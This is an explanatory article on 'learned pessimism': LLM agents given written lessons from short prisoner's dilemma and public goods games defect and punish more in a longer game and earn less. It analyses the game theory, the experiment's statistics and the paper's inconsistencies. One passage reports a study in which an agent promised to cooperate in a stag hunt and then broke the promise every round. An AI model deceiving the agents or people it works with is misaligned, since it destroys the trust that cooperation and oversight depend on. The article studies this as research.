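# Learned pessimism in language-model agents: how lessons from short defection games spread to games where cooperation can work

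## What are defection games, and how does an agent receive a lesson?

Learned pessimism is an error that language-model agents can make when they carry advice from one game into another. A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, a system trained to produce text, to choose actions. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) used the term for agents that expected others to defect, and so defected themselves, because of a lesson from a game whose conditions no longer held. An agent defects when it takes the action that is better for itself in that round whatever the others do, and cooperates when it takes the action that is better for the group.

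In one case, four agents began a ten-round game in which each could pay to punish the others. One agent ran on the model DeepSeek-V3, and its prompt (the text a model receives before it answers) included a short written lesson from each of three earlier, shorter games. One lesson, from a three-round game without punishment, was to defect from the first round, on the ground that three rounds leave no time to organise punishment. The DeepSeek agent cited the lessons from that game, wrote that "preemptive defection from Round 1 is the dominant strategy", and defected at once. The reason for that advice no longer applied, because the new game had ten rounds and a punishment stage. Groups that had read such lessons earned less, on average, than groups that had read none.

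Whether the agent made a mistake depends on the games' payoffs and what the players know about how long each game will last.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard defection game is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose whether to cooperate or defect, at the same time and without any binding agreement. Madmoun and Lahlou used the following payoffs, given as one player's points for one round.

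| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 point and cooperating earns none. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so game theorists say that it dominates cooperation.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium because a player who switched to cooperation would fall from 1 point to 0. If both players cooperate, either could rise from 3 points to 5 by defecting, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. The dilemma is that the only equilibrium gives each player 1 point when both could have had 3. A game whose only equilibrium for self-interested players is general defection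 is called a defection-equilibrium game.

Madmoun and Lahlou also used a four-player version, in which each player makes a single choice that applies against all three others. A cooperator earns 3 points for every other cooperator. A defector earns 5 points for every cooperator and 1 for every other defector. If all four cooperate, they get 9 points each, and if all four defect, they get 3 each. A lone defector gets 15, and a lone cooperator gets nothing. The prompt the agents read gave defectors a flat 1 point instead of 1 point for each other defector. Under either rule, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the others do.

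### Known and unknown horizons

Repeating the game changes the problem because a player can respond to a defection in a later round. How much it changes depends on the horizon, which is what the players know about how many rounds the game will last or how likely another round is.

If the two-player game lasts exactly three rounds and both players know this, game theorists solve it by backward induction, starting from the last round.

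Round 3 is effectively a single prisoner's dilemma, because there is no later round in which anyone could respond. Both players defect and get 1 point each, whatever happened earlier. They can foresee this in round 2, so they have no reason to cooperate then, and both defect again. In round 1, the remaining two rounds are worth 2 points to each player whatever happens, so defecting is again the better choice. It earns 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Both players therefore defect in all three rounds and finish with 3 points each, while steady cooperation would have given them 9 each.

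One agent, running on the model Mixtral, explicitly stated the first of these steps. After two rounds of mutual cooperation, it defected in round 3, giving as its reason that no future rounds remained.

Defection dominates within a single round, but always defecting is not a dominant strategy for the three-round game. Against an opponent who cooperates until the first defection, a player who always defects earns 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 points, while a player who cooperates twice and then defects earns 3 + 3 + 5 = 11. Backward induction rules out the second plan only because it rules out such an opponent. It requires each player to be certain that the other is rational, that the other is certain of the same thing, and so on. A little doubt can make early cooperation sensible even in a finite game. The lesson in the opening case described early defection as the "dominant strategy", and the DeepSeek agent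 repeated the phrase, but this was strictly false even for three rounds.

The argument applies equally to games of 3, 10 or 100 rounds, provided that the players know which round is the last. Madmoun and Lahlou put the number of rounds in the prompts for all their games, including the ten-round one. Making a game longer is therefore not enough to avoid the argument if the players know when it ends, and the case against the DeepSeek agent has to rest on more than the number of rounds.

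A game without a known end differs from a game of fixed length, and the distinction is nearly as old as the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025) traces the game to a 1950 experiment in which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play a hundred rounds. The mathematician John Nash drew the distinction in his comments on a draft of their report, and observed that a game that might always go on has an equilibrium in which players cooperate under a threat.

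The threat is a strategy now called grim trigger: cooperate until the other player defects, then defect in every round after that. Whether it can sustain cooperation depends on the continuation probability, the chance, after each round, that another round follows. Write δ for this probability and suppose that the opponent plays grim trigger. A player who always cooperates expects

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

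A player who defects now takes 5 points in this round. The opponent then defects for good, so the best available income afterwards is 1 point a round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and hence

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Defecting gains 2 points now and loses 2 points in every later round, so it scores higher only when fewer than one later round is expected. The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), where δ is the continuation probability, and it equals one when δ is 0.5. When δ is 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 points and defection 14. When δ is 0.25, cooperation is worth 4 points and defection about 5.3.

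Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, give a general formula for the threshold, g/(1 + g). The variable g is what a player gains by defecting on a cooperator, divided by what each player gains by moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. With the payoffs above, both amounts are 2 points, so g is 1 and the threshold is again one half.

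At this threshold the game lasts two rounds on average, which is shorter than the three-round game in which backward induction leads to defection in every round. A rule such as "cooperation fails in short games" therefore leaves out an important condition, which is that the players in the three-round game know which round is the last.

Above the threshold, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed. Two players who always defect are in equilibrium at any continuation probability, because neither can gain by cooperating alone. According to a family of results known as the folk theorem, if players care enough about the future, almost any pattern of average payoffs can arise in equilibrium, as long as the rules of the game allow it and no player gets less than they could secure alone. These patterns include full cooperation, full defection and many outcomes in between.

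Human players show the same spread. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled laboratory data from 15 papers and 2,415 participants. By the seventh repeated game, only about 49% of participants cooperated in round 1 even when the payoffs and continuation probability could support cooperation in equilibrium, compared with about 14% when they could not.

### Public goods, punishment and the stag hunt

The game in which the DeepSeek agent defected was a public goods game, which extends the dilemma from a choice between two actions to a choice of amount. Each of four players receives 20 tokens per round and secretly decides how many to put into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides the result equally among all four, whatever each of them gave. A player who contributes c tokens therefore ends the round with

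(20 − c) + 0.4 × (total contributions).

Each token a player contributes returns 0.4 tokens to that player and 1.6 tokens to the group as a whole. The player loses 0.6 tokens on each contribution, so contributing nothing is the best choice whatever the others do, even though the group gains 0.6 tokens each time and does best when everyone contributes everything. Each player ends the round with 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything and 20 if no one contributes. If three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the fourth ends with 44 and the others with 24. Economists call the fourth player a free rider, and defection in this game means free riding.

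Madmoun and Lahlou used the game twice. A short version without punishment served as preparation. Their rules give it three rounds, although a lesson printed in the same paper describes it as a six-round game. The ten-round version with punishment was the target game, in which they measured the effect of the earlier lessons. If nobody punished, each player would finish the ten rounds with 200 tokens if everyone always free rode, and with 320 if everyone always contributed in full. In a side experiment, they raised the multiplier to 4, so that each contributed token returned exactly one token to its giver and free riding no longer dominated.

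The punishment stage follows the contributions in every round of the target game. Each player sees what the others gave and may spend tokens to reduce their earnings. Each token spent removes three from the player it targets. A free rider among three full contributors gains 12 tokens by giving nothing, so the others can cancel that gain by spending four tokens between them. Every token spent on punishment lowers the group's total earnings by four, because nobody receives the token spent or the three removed. A group that contributes well but punishes often can therefore end up poorer than one that does neither.

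The design comes from experiments with people. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, used the same 20 tokens, groups of four, return of 0.4 and ten rounds, but a different schedule of punishment costs. They also explain what happens if all players are rational, care only about money and know this of one another. Nobody punishes in the last round, because punishing costs tokens and there is no later round in which to recover them. Without punishment, nobody contributes. By backward induction, the same is true of every earlier round. Under these strict assumptions the punishment stage changes nothing, and the DeepSeek agent's decision would have been correct. But Fehr and Gächter's participants contributed heavily once they could punish, so an agent that wants to earn well has to consider how the other players will actually behave.

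The last of the games is the stag hunt, in which no action dominates. In Madmoun and Lahlou's version, four players each choose to hunt stag or hare. If all hunt stag, they get 10 points each. If anyone hunts hare, the hare hunters get 3 points each and the stag hunters get nothing. The game has two equilibria in which no player chooses at random, one where everyone hunts stag and one where everyone hunts hare. All the players prefer the first, but hunting stag is worth the risk only if a player thinks there is at least a 30% chance that the other three will do the same. If those three decide independently and are equally likely to hunt stag, each must be about 67% likely to do so.

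A player's expectations about the others can therefore change its best choice in a stag hunt, but not in a single prisoner's dilemma. A player who expects the others to hunt hare does best to hunt hare too, and by doing so spoils the stag hunt for everyone.

Dal Bó and Fréchette point out that the indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma resembles a stag hunt once the continuation probability is high enough. Suppose this probability is 0.9 and players choose only between grim trigger and always defecting. Two grim-trigger players average 30 points each, and two constant defectors average 10. When the two types meet, the defector averages 14 and the grim-trigger player 9. A player who wrongly expects cooperation therefore loses 1 point, while one who wrongly expects defection loses 16.

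### How a lesson reaches an agent

A model's weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine what text it produces. In these experiments the weights stay fixed while the agents play, so an agent can carry a lesson from one game to the next only if the lesson is in its prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning.

The simplest way to give an agent a lesson is to copy the record of play into its prompt. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, turned each game's payoffs into a written description and asked two models for their choices. They then added the choices and scores to both prompts and asked again, for ten rounds. The models had to draw their own conclusions from the full record.

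In place of the record of past play, a lesson gives the agent a conclusion drawn from it. After the agent plays, a model writes a short text on what worked or failed, and a program places that text in the prompt for the next task. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) built an early form of this in *Reflexion*. One model acts, an evaluator scores the attempt, and another model reads the attempt and the score and writes advice. The advice goes into a memory that usually holds one to three entries, which the first model reads before trying again. An agent with this memory eventually completed 130 of 134 household tasks in a text-based simulator. On a question-answering test, adding the written reflection raised accuracy by 8 percentage points over supplying only the record of the latest attempt. These results show that written lessons can help, at least when the agent returns to the task that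 produced them.

Before their agents moved on to a different game, Madmoun and Lahlou sent a summary of the finished one to a separate model, Claude Opus 4.1. The summary gave the game's name, the numbers of players and rounds, the average payoff, the cooperation rate and how it changed over the rounds, the main patterns of behaviour and any earlier lessons. Claude replied with a lesson of two or three sentences, which the program placed at the start of every agent's standing instructions for the next game. Lessons accumulated, so agents that had gone through the longest sequence entered the target game with three. Because every player had read the same advice, a lesson that favoured defection could bring about the defection it predicted.

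Claude's instructions were to write "concrete, actionable principles for future games". Claude didn't have to state the conditions under which a lesson holds, such as three rounds or no punishment, but it often did. The lesson from the four-player game included the number of rounds and the difficulty of punishing anyone in so short a time, so a reader who compared these conditions with the new rules had enough information to set the advice aside.

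Designers of agent memory have good reasons to want general advice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026)

A handbook on building such systems describes an agent that fails three times at a coding problem and stores the insight that it keeps forgetting to handle empty input. The handbook calls such insights "context-independent generalizations". Checking for empty input is sound advice for almost any program, but defecting from round 1 is sound only under particular conditions, and if an agent stores both lessons in the same form, the format doesn't distinguish them. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent memory, describes the related danger that outdated knowledge can still look relevant to the current task and often fails without any visible sign.

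Memory of some kind is now a normal part of agent design. Luo and colleagues call it an "architectural cornerstone" and describe how it has developed from storing records to correcting them, and then to extracting rules from many episodes at once. They say most agents' memories are still tied to specific tasks. The original method, Reflexion, also remains in use. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (October 2026) tests a Reflexion agent with a memory of three entries. It is less clear how many commercial agents rely on written lessons rather than plain records.

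The evidence that an agent has relied on a lesson comes largely from its reasoning trace, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Madmoun and Lahlou required each agent to fill in a field for step-by-step reasoning and then one for its action. In the public goods game, they also asked it to predict what the others would do. In its trace, the DeepSeek agent names the earlier lessons, predicts mutual defection and derives its decision from that prediction. The trace may or may not be a full account of what produced the decision.

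## What did the experiment that found learned pessimism do, and how far do its numbers go?

The DeepSeek agent's trace shows how one agent reasoned on one occasion. The evidence that lessons lowered earnings more generally comes from comparing groups of agents that had read different lessons or no lessons.

Madmoun and Lahlou released their paper as a preprint in October 2025 and published it in March 2026 at EACL, the conference of the European Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They compared two ways of getting agents to cooperate. Letting agents send each other a single word before acting helped. The second method was a curriculum, in which agents played a sequence of simpler games and received lessons from them before playing a harder one. They designed the curriculum to teach reciprocity first and then add complications, but agents that went through it earned 27.4%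 less than agents with no preparation.

### Four conditions

Each group had four agents, running on Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3, and the program randomly assigned the models to player positions. The temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, was 0.7, so the same prompt could lead to different choices. In the target game, each agent's only stated objective was to maximise its own score. An agent that free rode on the group was therefore not disobeying its instructions. The case against the lessons is that the agents that read them ended up with lower scores themselves.

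Madmoun and Lahlou ran 30 trials in each of four conditions. In each trial, one group played any preparatory games its condition required, then the ten-round public goods game with punishment. The payoffs below are tokens per player over those ten rounds.

| Condition | Preparatory games | Average payoff | Difference from control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 211.7 | |
| Direct precursor | Short public goods game | 199.0 | −12.7 (−6%) |
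| Scrambled curriculum | Games from the curriculum, out of order | 182.0 | −29.7 (−14%) |
| Full curriculum | Two-player prisoner's dilemma, four-player prisoner's dilemma, short public goods game | 153.6 | −58.1 (−27%) |

The direct precursor condition tested whether playing one closely related game was enough preparation. The scrambled curriculum tested whether the order of the games mattered, beyond the experience of playing them.

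Claude Opus 4.1 wrote new lessons in each trial from the record of that trial's games, so a single badly worded text can't explain the low payoff in the full curriculum. But the lessons within a trial were not independent. Claude saw the earlier ones and was told to consider how the new one built on or contradicted them, so a pessimistic first lesson could influence the second and third.

In the first full-curriculum trial, the agents began both prisoner's dilemmas by cooperating, then defected in round 3. The prompt for the four-player version included advice that trust and reputation were crucial to lasting cooperation. The argument for defecting from the first round came from Claude's interpretation of how these games ended.

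The scrambled condition may not isolate the effect of order. The target game came last in every condition, so it was stage 4 of the full curriculum, but it is labelled stage 3 in the one reasoning trace that Madmoun and Lahlou print from a scrambled trial. If that label is right, the scrambled groups played two preparatory games and read two lessons, instead of three of each. The four conditions would then have had zero, one, two and three lessons, and the average payoff would have fallen with each additional lesson, by 12.7, 17.0 and 28.4 tokens. That pattern would fit cumulative harm from the lessons, but the gap between the scrambled and full conditions could then come from the number of lessons, which games were included, or their order.

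### The neutral-lesson test

The control group doesn't rule out prompt length as an explanation. Agents in the other three conditions had longer prompts as well as strategic advice, and the extra text might have distracted them from the rules regardless of its content.

Madmoun and Lahlou tested whether extra prompt text alone lowered payoffs by giving some groups neutral lessons with no strategic content. These groups earned an average of 251.1 tokens, 97.5 more than the full-curriculum groups, which is the largest gap in the experiment. Both sets of agents had extra text in their prompts, so its mere presence does not explain the low payoffs. The comparison with the control group cannot rule out that explanation, so this result is the strongest evidence in the paper that the content of the lessons lowered payoffs. The comparison with neutral lessons would be cleanest if they matched the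 real lessons in number and length.

Agents with neutral lessons earned 39.4 tokens more than agents with no lessons, a larger difference than the one between the control group and the scrambled curriculum. The reason is unknown. Extra text may make these models play more cooperatively even when it contains no advice, the two conditions may have differed in some other way, or the neutral groups may have earned more by chance. Until this is resolved, we can only say that the full curriculum reduced earnings by 58.1 tokens compared with no lessons and by 97.5 compared with neutral lessons.

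The neutral lessons also contained no strategy, so they differed from the real ones in more than pessimism. A third set of lessons, equally strategic but in favour of cooperation, would have shown whether pessimistic advice in particular harms agents or whether any firm advice that doesn't suit the new game does.

### Payoffs below universal defection

The full-curriculum groups averaged 153.6 tokens per player, less than the 200 they would have earned if every agent had kept all its tokens and punished no one.

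The rules of the game show where the missing tokens must have gone. Let C be the number of tokens the average player contributes over the ten rounds, from 0 to 200. Let P be the number of tokens that the whole group spends on punishment. Each contributed token gains the group 0.6 tokens, and each token spent on punishment costs it four, or one per player on average. The average payoff is therefore

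200 + 0.6C − P.

Many combinations of C and P give the same payoff, but the formula implies a minimum level of contributions for any payoff above 200 and a minimum level of punishment for any payoff below 200.

| Condition | Average payoff | Minimum that the payoff implies |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral lessons | 251.1 | Players contributed 43% of their tokens |
| Control | 211.7 | Players contributed 10% of their tokens |
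| Direct precursor | 199.0 | Punishment cost 1.0 token per player |
| Scrambled curriculum | 182.0 | Punishment cost 18.0 tokens per player |
| Full curriculum | 153.6 | Punishment cost 46.4 tokens per player |

The last figure assumes that the full-curriculum groups contributed nothing. If they contributed an average of 5 tokens per round, they gained 30 tokens each from the common pot, and punishment must have cost 76.4.

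Learned pessimism could lead agents to expect defection and to defect, but that would not lower their payoff to 153.6 tokens unless somebody also punished. If all four agents had followed the advice to defect from the first round and had never punished anyone, they would have earned 200 tokens each, only 11.7 less than the control group. The actual shortfall was 58.1, about five times as large.

An agent that cares only about its own score and expects the others to defect whatever happens has no reason to punish, because punishment costs tokens. Some agents must therefore have had another motive, such as changing the others' behaviour or retaliating. It's plausible that the lessons led some agents to free ride and that others punished them, so the group missed the gains from contributing and also lost tokens to punishment. In that case, pessimism would have started the losses and punishment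 would have accounted for much of them. It's also possible that the lessons encouraged punishment directly. Several of them listed the lack of punishment as a reason cooperation had failed, so an agent reading them could infer that cooperation now needed a lot of punishment. The average payoffs do not distinguish between these possibilities.

The contributions over time support the idea that the difference between the groups developed partly during play. Madmoun and Lahlou found that the control group kept up the highest average contributions, that contributions fell fastest in the full curriculum, and that the gap between the two widened as the game went on. If the full-curriculum agents had all followed the advice to defect immediately, the gap would have been widest in round 1 and could only have narrowed as the control group's contributions declined. The gap grew instead, so at least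 some of the full-curriculum agents were contributing at the start.

A trace from the direct-precursor condition also shows that a lesson from the short game did not always produce early defection. In round 1 of that trial's target game, the four agents contributed an average of 13 of their 20 tokens. The Qwen agent considered spending 10 tokens to take 30 from the lowest contributor, who had given 10, but decided against it.

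Punishment reduced earnings in the control condition too. In round 10 of one control trial, another Qwen agent wrote that contributions had averaged about 12 tokens and that it had been "heavily punished" even though it gave about as much as the others. Ten rounds of 12-token contributions would earn each player 272 tokens if nobody punished. If the control groups generally contributed that much, punishment must have lowered their average earnings by about 60 tokens per player, to 211.7.

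Language-model agents can use punishment badly even without having read any lessons. Teo (2026) found this in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, using smaller models of the Qwen 2.5 family. Groups of four played a ten-round game under almost the same rules. When people play such games, punishment raises last-round contributions by about 12 tokens. Among Teo's agents, it lowered them by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on model size.

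Part of the reason may be whom the agents punished. In three of the six model sizes, players who contributed more received more punishment, and in two of those the pattern appeared in round 1, before anyone had a punishment to avenge. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, punished low contributors instead, but its groups still contributed slightly less when punishment was available. Teo treats the targeting results as tentative because they changed with model size and prompt wording. The program counted any answer it couldn't read as no punishment, so the true amount of punishment may have been higher.

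The Qwen model that Madmoun and Lahlou used has 72 billion parameters and played alongside three other models, so Teo's results do not carry over directly. But they show that a group of agents with a punishment stage can lose money for reasons unrelated to learned pessimism. To explain the lesson effect more fully, we would need contributions and punishment reported separately for each condition.

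### What a cooperation rate of zero means

Madmoun and Lahlou report a cooperation rate of 0.0% for the neutral-lesson groups that earned an average of 251.1 tokens. This rate cannot mean that the agents contributed nothing, because they would then have earned at most 200. To average 251.1, they must have contributed at least 43% of their tokens, or about 8.5 per player in each round, and more if anyone punished.

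The rate must therefore be something other than the share of tokens contributed. It may count a player as cooperating only if the contribution reaches some threshold. If the threshold were the full 20 tokens, a player who gave 19 would count as a defector, and a fairly generous group could score zero. The payoffs are the better guide to how these groups played, although they reflect punishment as well as contributions.

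The choice of measure may have affected the lessons as well as the results. After each preparatory game, Claude received a summary that included the cooperation rate and how it changed over the rounds. One of the printed lessons describes a "rapid collapse from 50% to 0% cooperation" in the short public goods game. If the program calculated that rate in the same way, contributions may have fallen without disappearing, and Claude could not have told this from the rate alone. Some of the pessimism in the lessons would then have come from the summary rather than the agents' behaviour. However, the summary also gave the average payoff, from which a careful reader could have worked out that some contributions had continued.

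### Which differences are larger than chance

The payoffs are averages over a limited number of games that vary from one trial to the next. The four players in a game affect one another's payoffs, so each trial counts as one independent observation, and 30 trials give 30 observations rather than 120.

How large a gap has to be depends on the standard deviation, which measures how far individual trials typically lie from their average. If two conditions have 30 trials each and the same standard deviation s, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

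s × √(2/30) ≈ 0.26s.

By the usual 5% criterion, a difference is statistically significant if it is more than about two standard errors, which here is 0.52 standard deviations. Dividing each difference by 0.52 gives the largest standard deviation at which it would still be significant. The table assumes that the neutral-lesson condition also had 30 trials.

| Comparison | Gap in tokens | Largest standard deviation at which the gap exceeds chance |
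|---|---|---|
| Control and direct precursor | 12.7 | 25 |
| Scrambled and full curriculum | 28.4 | 55 |
| Control and scrambled curriculum | 29.7 | 57 |
| Neutral lessons and control | 39.4 | 76 |
| Control and full curriculum | 58.1 | 112 |
| Neutral lessons and full curriculum | 97.5 | 189 |

The gap between the control and direct-precursor groups is too small to count as an effect. If 27 of 30 groups earned the 200 tokens of universal defection and three earned the 320 of full cooperation, their average would be 212, very close to the control group's. Their standard deviation would be about 37, well above the limit of 25. Without the three cooperative groups, the average would be 200, close to the direct precursor's 199.0, so three such groups would be enough to produce the whole difference. Punishment makes the payoffs even more variable.

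Chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap between the control condition and the full curriculum. No group can average more than 320 tokens, so a standard deviation of 112 in the control condition would require an almost even split between groups near full cooperation and groups that earned about 100. Payoffs in the full curriculum could have varied more, because punishment can reduce them sharply, but this doesn't make chance a likely explanation. Correcting for the comparison of three conditions with the same control lowers the limit from 112 to about 91, which doesn't change that judgement. Chance is even less likely to explain the difference between neutral lessons and the full curriculum.

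Comparisons involving the intermediate conditions are less certain. If the standard deviation were 50 tokens, the scrambled curriculum would differ from both the control group and the full curriculum by more than chance would explain, but if it were 60, chance could explain both differences. The decline across the four conditions may therefore be less steady than it looks.

A test of this kind accounts only for chance variation within an experiment, not for changes to the prompt, the program or the models between sets of trials. There is some sign of such a change. In another table, Madmoun and Lahlou report an average of 184.4 tokens for the same game without lessons or messages, but the control group, which also had neither, averaged 211.7.

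This difference of 27.3 tokens is nearly half the size of the main effect. If 184.4 were the right baseline, the drop from the full curriculum would be 30.8 tokens, or 17%, instead of 27%. The scrambled curriculum's 182.0 would be only 2.4 tokens worse than having no lessons, and the direct precursor's 199.0 would be 14.6 tokens better. The control trials are still the natural comparison because they belong to the same set of conditions, but readers can't trust a figure as precise as 27.4% when two measurements of what looks like the same thing differ this much.

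Small changes in wording can have large effects on these models. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) ran a five-round stag hunt with the same four models, in which every player broadcast a word before choosing. When the prompt told agents which messages they could see, all four hunted stag in 70% of rounds. When the prompt left out that information and the number of players, they did so in 100%, although they could still see the same messages. A similar difference in prompts could explain the gap between 184.4 and 211.7, and perhaps also the surprisingly high payoff with neutral lessons.

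### Inconsistencies in the paper

The short public goods game lasts three rounds in the rules but six in a lesson and in Madmoun and Lahlou's commentary on one of the traces. This discrepancy affects how to interpret the result, because six rounds are not many fewer than ten. If the preparatory game lasted six, the main reason its lesson no longer applied would be the new punishment stage, not the longer horizon.

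A length of six rounds also fits the results of a separate test on three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview. That test used the punishment game with the multiplier raised from 1.6 to 4. If everyone contributes everything, each player earns 80 tokens a round, which comes to 800 over ten rounds or 480 over six. The reported payoff for groups with full cooperation is 480.0. The printed prompt gives the game's length as ten rounds. If the OpenAI agents received that prompt and played only six, they were misinformed about the length.

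In that test, the groups that could not send messages had a reported cooperation rate of 0.0% and an average payoff of 192.1. They would have earned 120 over six rounds if no one had contributed, so they must have contributed at least 20% of their tokens. The cooperation rate again does not reflect these contributions.

The stag hunt has a similar mismatch, with three rounds in the rules and ten in the prompt. The evidence is better for the main experiment, where the Qwen agent that complained of heavy punishment in the control condition was playing round 10 and recognised it as the last. At least that trial therefore ran to its stated length, and the minimum figures for contributions and punishment above depend on that length.

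The versions of the paper also differ. In the EACL abstract, Madmoun and Lahlou report that one-word messages raised cooperation in the stag hunt from 0% to 48.3%. A version of the preprint gives 96.7% instead of 48.3%, and El Mir and colleagues, who include Lahlou, cite the higher figure. It is twice the lower one, which would happen if the same count were divided by two different totals. For example, 29 out of 60 is 48.3%, and 29 out of 30 is 96.7%. One calculation may have counted both the message and the action in each round, while the other counted only the action, but this is a guess.

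Both abstracts give the same 27.4% loss from the curriculum, and neither mentions the neutral-lesson test. The preprint's design description also lists only the control group and the three curricula, which suggests that the neutral lessons were added later. Naming the version when citing the 251.1 figure would therefore help readers, since another version may not include the test.

The preprint abstract with the higher figure includes a broader conclusion that optimising for short-term rationality can undermine the aims of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. The EACL abstract omits it. The narrower wording suits the evidence better because the experiment tested one kind of curriculum on one target game.

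### Limits of the design

Madmoun and Lahlou acknowledge that their curriculum began with defection games and that they did not test one that began with cooperation. An obvious alternative was to start with the stag hunt, in which agents can learn that trusting the others benefits them. Without such a sequence, the experiment can't show whether curricula in general are harmful or only those that teach agents to defect.

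They also point out that Claude wrote the lessons from a statistical summary. People who had watched the games, or another model with different instructions, might have written more cautious advice. The experiment measured the combined effect of the games and this method of summarising them. Separating the two would require giving some agents the plain record of the earlier games instead of the lesson.

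All four agents in a group read the same lessons, so it is unclear whether an agent earned less because the lessons misled it or because they changed how the other three behaved. A trial in which only one agent read the lessons would help separate these explanations. If that agent defected while the others were willing to cooperate, its pessimism about them would clearly have been wrong.

The averages also combine four models that can behave very differently. In their stag hunt, El Mir and colleagues made one player promise to hunt stag and then hunt hare in every round. After the first broken promise, the Mixtral and DeepSeek agents hunted hare for the rest of the game in every trial where they were not the deceiver. The Qwen agents did so in only 2 of 15 trials and the Llama agents in 3 of 13. Lessons that affected only one or two of the models could therefore have lowered the whole group's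 payoff. The DeepSeek agent in the opening case also may not be typical of the other three.

All four models came out in 2024, and much more capable ones have since replaced them. The test on OpenAI models compared groups that could send a one-word message with groups that could not. None of those agents received lessons, so the test does not extend the finding about lessons to OpenAI models.

The later studies closest to the experiment did not test the lesson effect either. El Mir and colleagues ran 720 trials of the stag hunt, but each began with an empty history and no memory of earlier games, so nothing could carry over. Teo used almost the same target game but gave the agents no lessons from other games. The evidence that learned pessimism affects payoffs still comes from one set of trials by one team. Repeating only the control, neutral-lesson and full-curriculum conditions, with contributions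 and punishment recorded separately, would answer several questions that the published averages leave open.

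## When is expecting defection a mistake?

Madmoun and Lahlou treat the DeepSeek agent's early defection as a failure to reconsider its incentives in a longer game with punishment. But the players also knew which round of the longer game would be the last, so defection follows from backward induction in that game too.

### The case that the lesson was right

For agents told only to maximise their own scores, backward induction rules out both punishment and contributions in all ten rounds. On this view, the advice in the lesson is right for a game of any known length, but the reason given for it, that the game is short, is a bad one. The agents that made a mistake were those in the control group that contributed.

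*Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* notes that every Nash equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma repeated a fixed number of times leads to defection in every round, however clever the strategies. So does every correlated equilibrium, in which players can also base their choices on shared signals.

The low payoffs don't refute the argument either, because in a prisoner's dilemma two players who reason correctly earn less than two who mistakenly cooperate. If the lessons had corrected that mistake in four agents, their earnings would have fallen.

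Simulations offer some support for expecting defection. In *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Nachbar (1989) studied populations in which successful strategies spread, and found that defectors eventually exploit cooperation and drive it out. Cooperation had done well in political scientist Robert Axelrod's famous simulation, but Nachbar traced this to limits on the available strategies, which had removed the equilibrium where everyone defects. Even in Nachbar's simulations, partial cooperation could flourish for long periods before defectors drove it out.

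The argument defends the advice better than it defends how the groups played, since agents that followed backward induction would never have punished.

The punishment stage also makes the target game different from a prisoner's dilemma in theory. Suppose every player contributes 20 tokens and plans to spend two tokens on punishing anyone who gives less. A free rider would gain 12 tokens by not contributing and lose 18 to punishment. No player can gain by changing only their own plan, so full contribution is a Nash equilibrium even in the last round. Game theorists usually dismiss this equilibrium because a selfish player would not carry out the threat. But to free ride safely, an agent has to be sure that the others are selfish in this sense, and the prompt told each agent only its own objective.

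### What a little doubt does

In the main model of *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982), one player thinks there is a small chance that the other can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the opponent's previous move. If the other player is in fact self-interested and defects too soon, the defection reveals this, and both players then defect for the rest of the game. While many rounds remain, the self-interested player would lose more from the end of cooperation than it would gain from one defection. It therefore imitates tit-for-tat, and the unsure player has good reason to cooperate until the end is near.

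Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit. The limit depends on the payoffs and the initial doubt but not on the length of the game, so players in a long enough game cooperate in most rounds.

The proof gives little assurance for a game of only ten rounds. With Madmoun and Lahlou's two-player payoffs and a 10% chance of tit-for-tat, it guarantees the imitation only while more than 62 rounds remain. The true threshold may be much lower. In an example from Kreps and colleagues, the partner is certain to play tit-for-tat, so a rational player would defect only in the last round, but their formula allows for defection in the last ten.

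Doubt about the number of rounds can have a similar effect. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that cooperation becomes possible when the number falls very slightly short of being common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. The agents in the target game had little reason for this kind of doubt, since their rules stated the number, but they had more reason to be unsure about one another.

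### How likely a cooperative partner has to be

A simpler calculation shows how much doubt is enough in a short game. Suppose a partner plays grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always defects. The game lasts T rounds, with payoffs of 3, 1, 0 and 5. A player can always defect, or can cooperate in every round but the last, switching to defection earlier only if the partner defects. The two plans earn the following totals.

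| | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | T + 4 | T |
| Cooperate until the last round | 3T + 2 | T − 1 |

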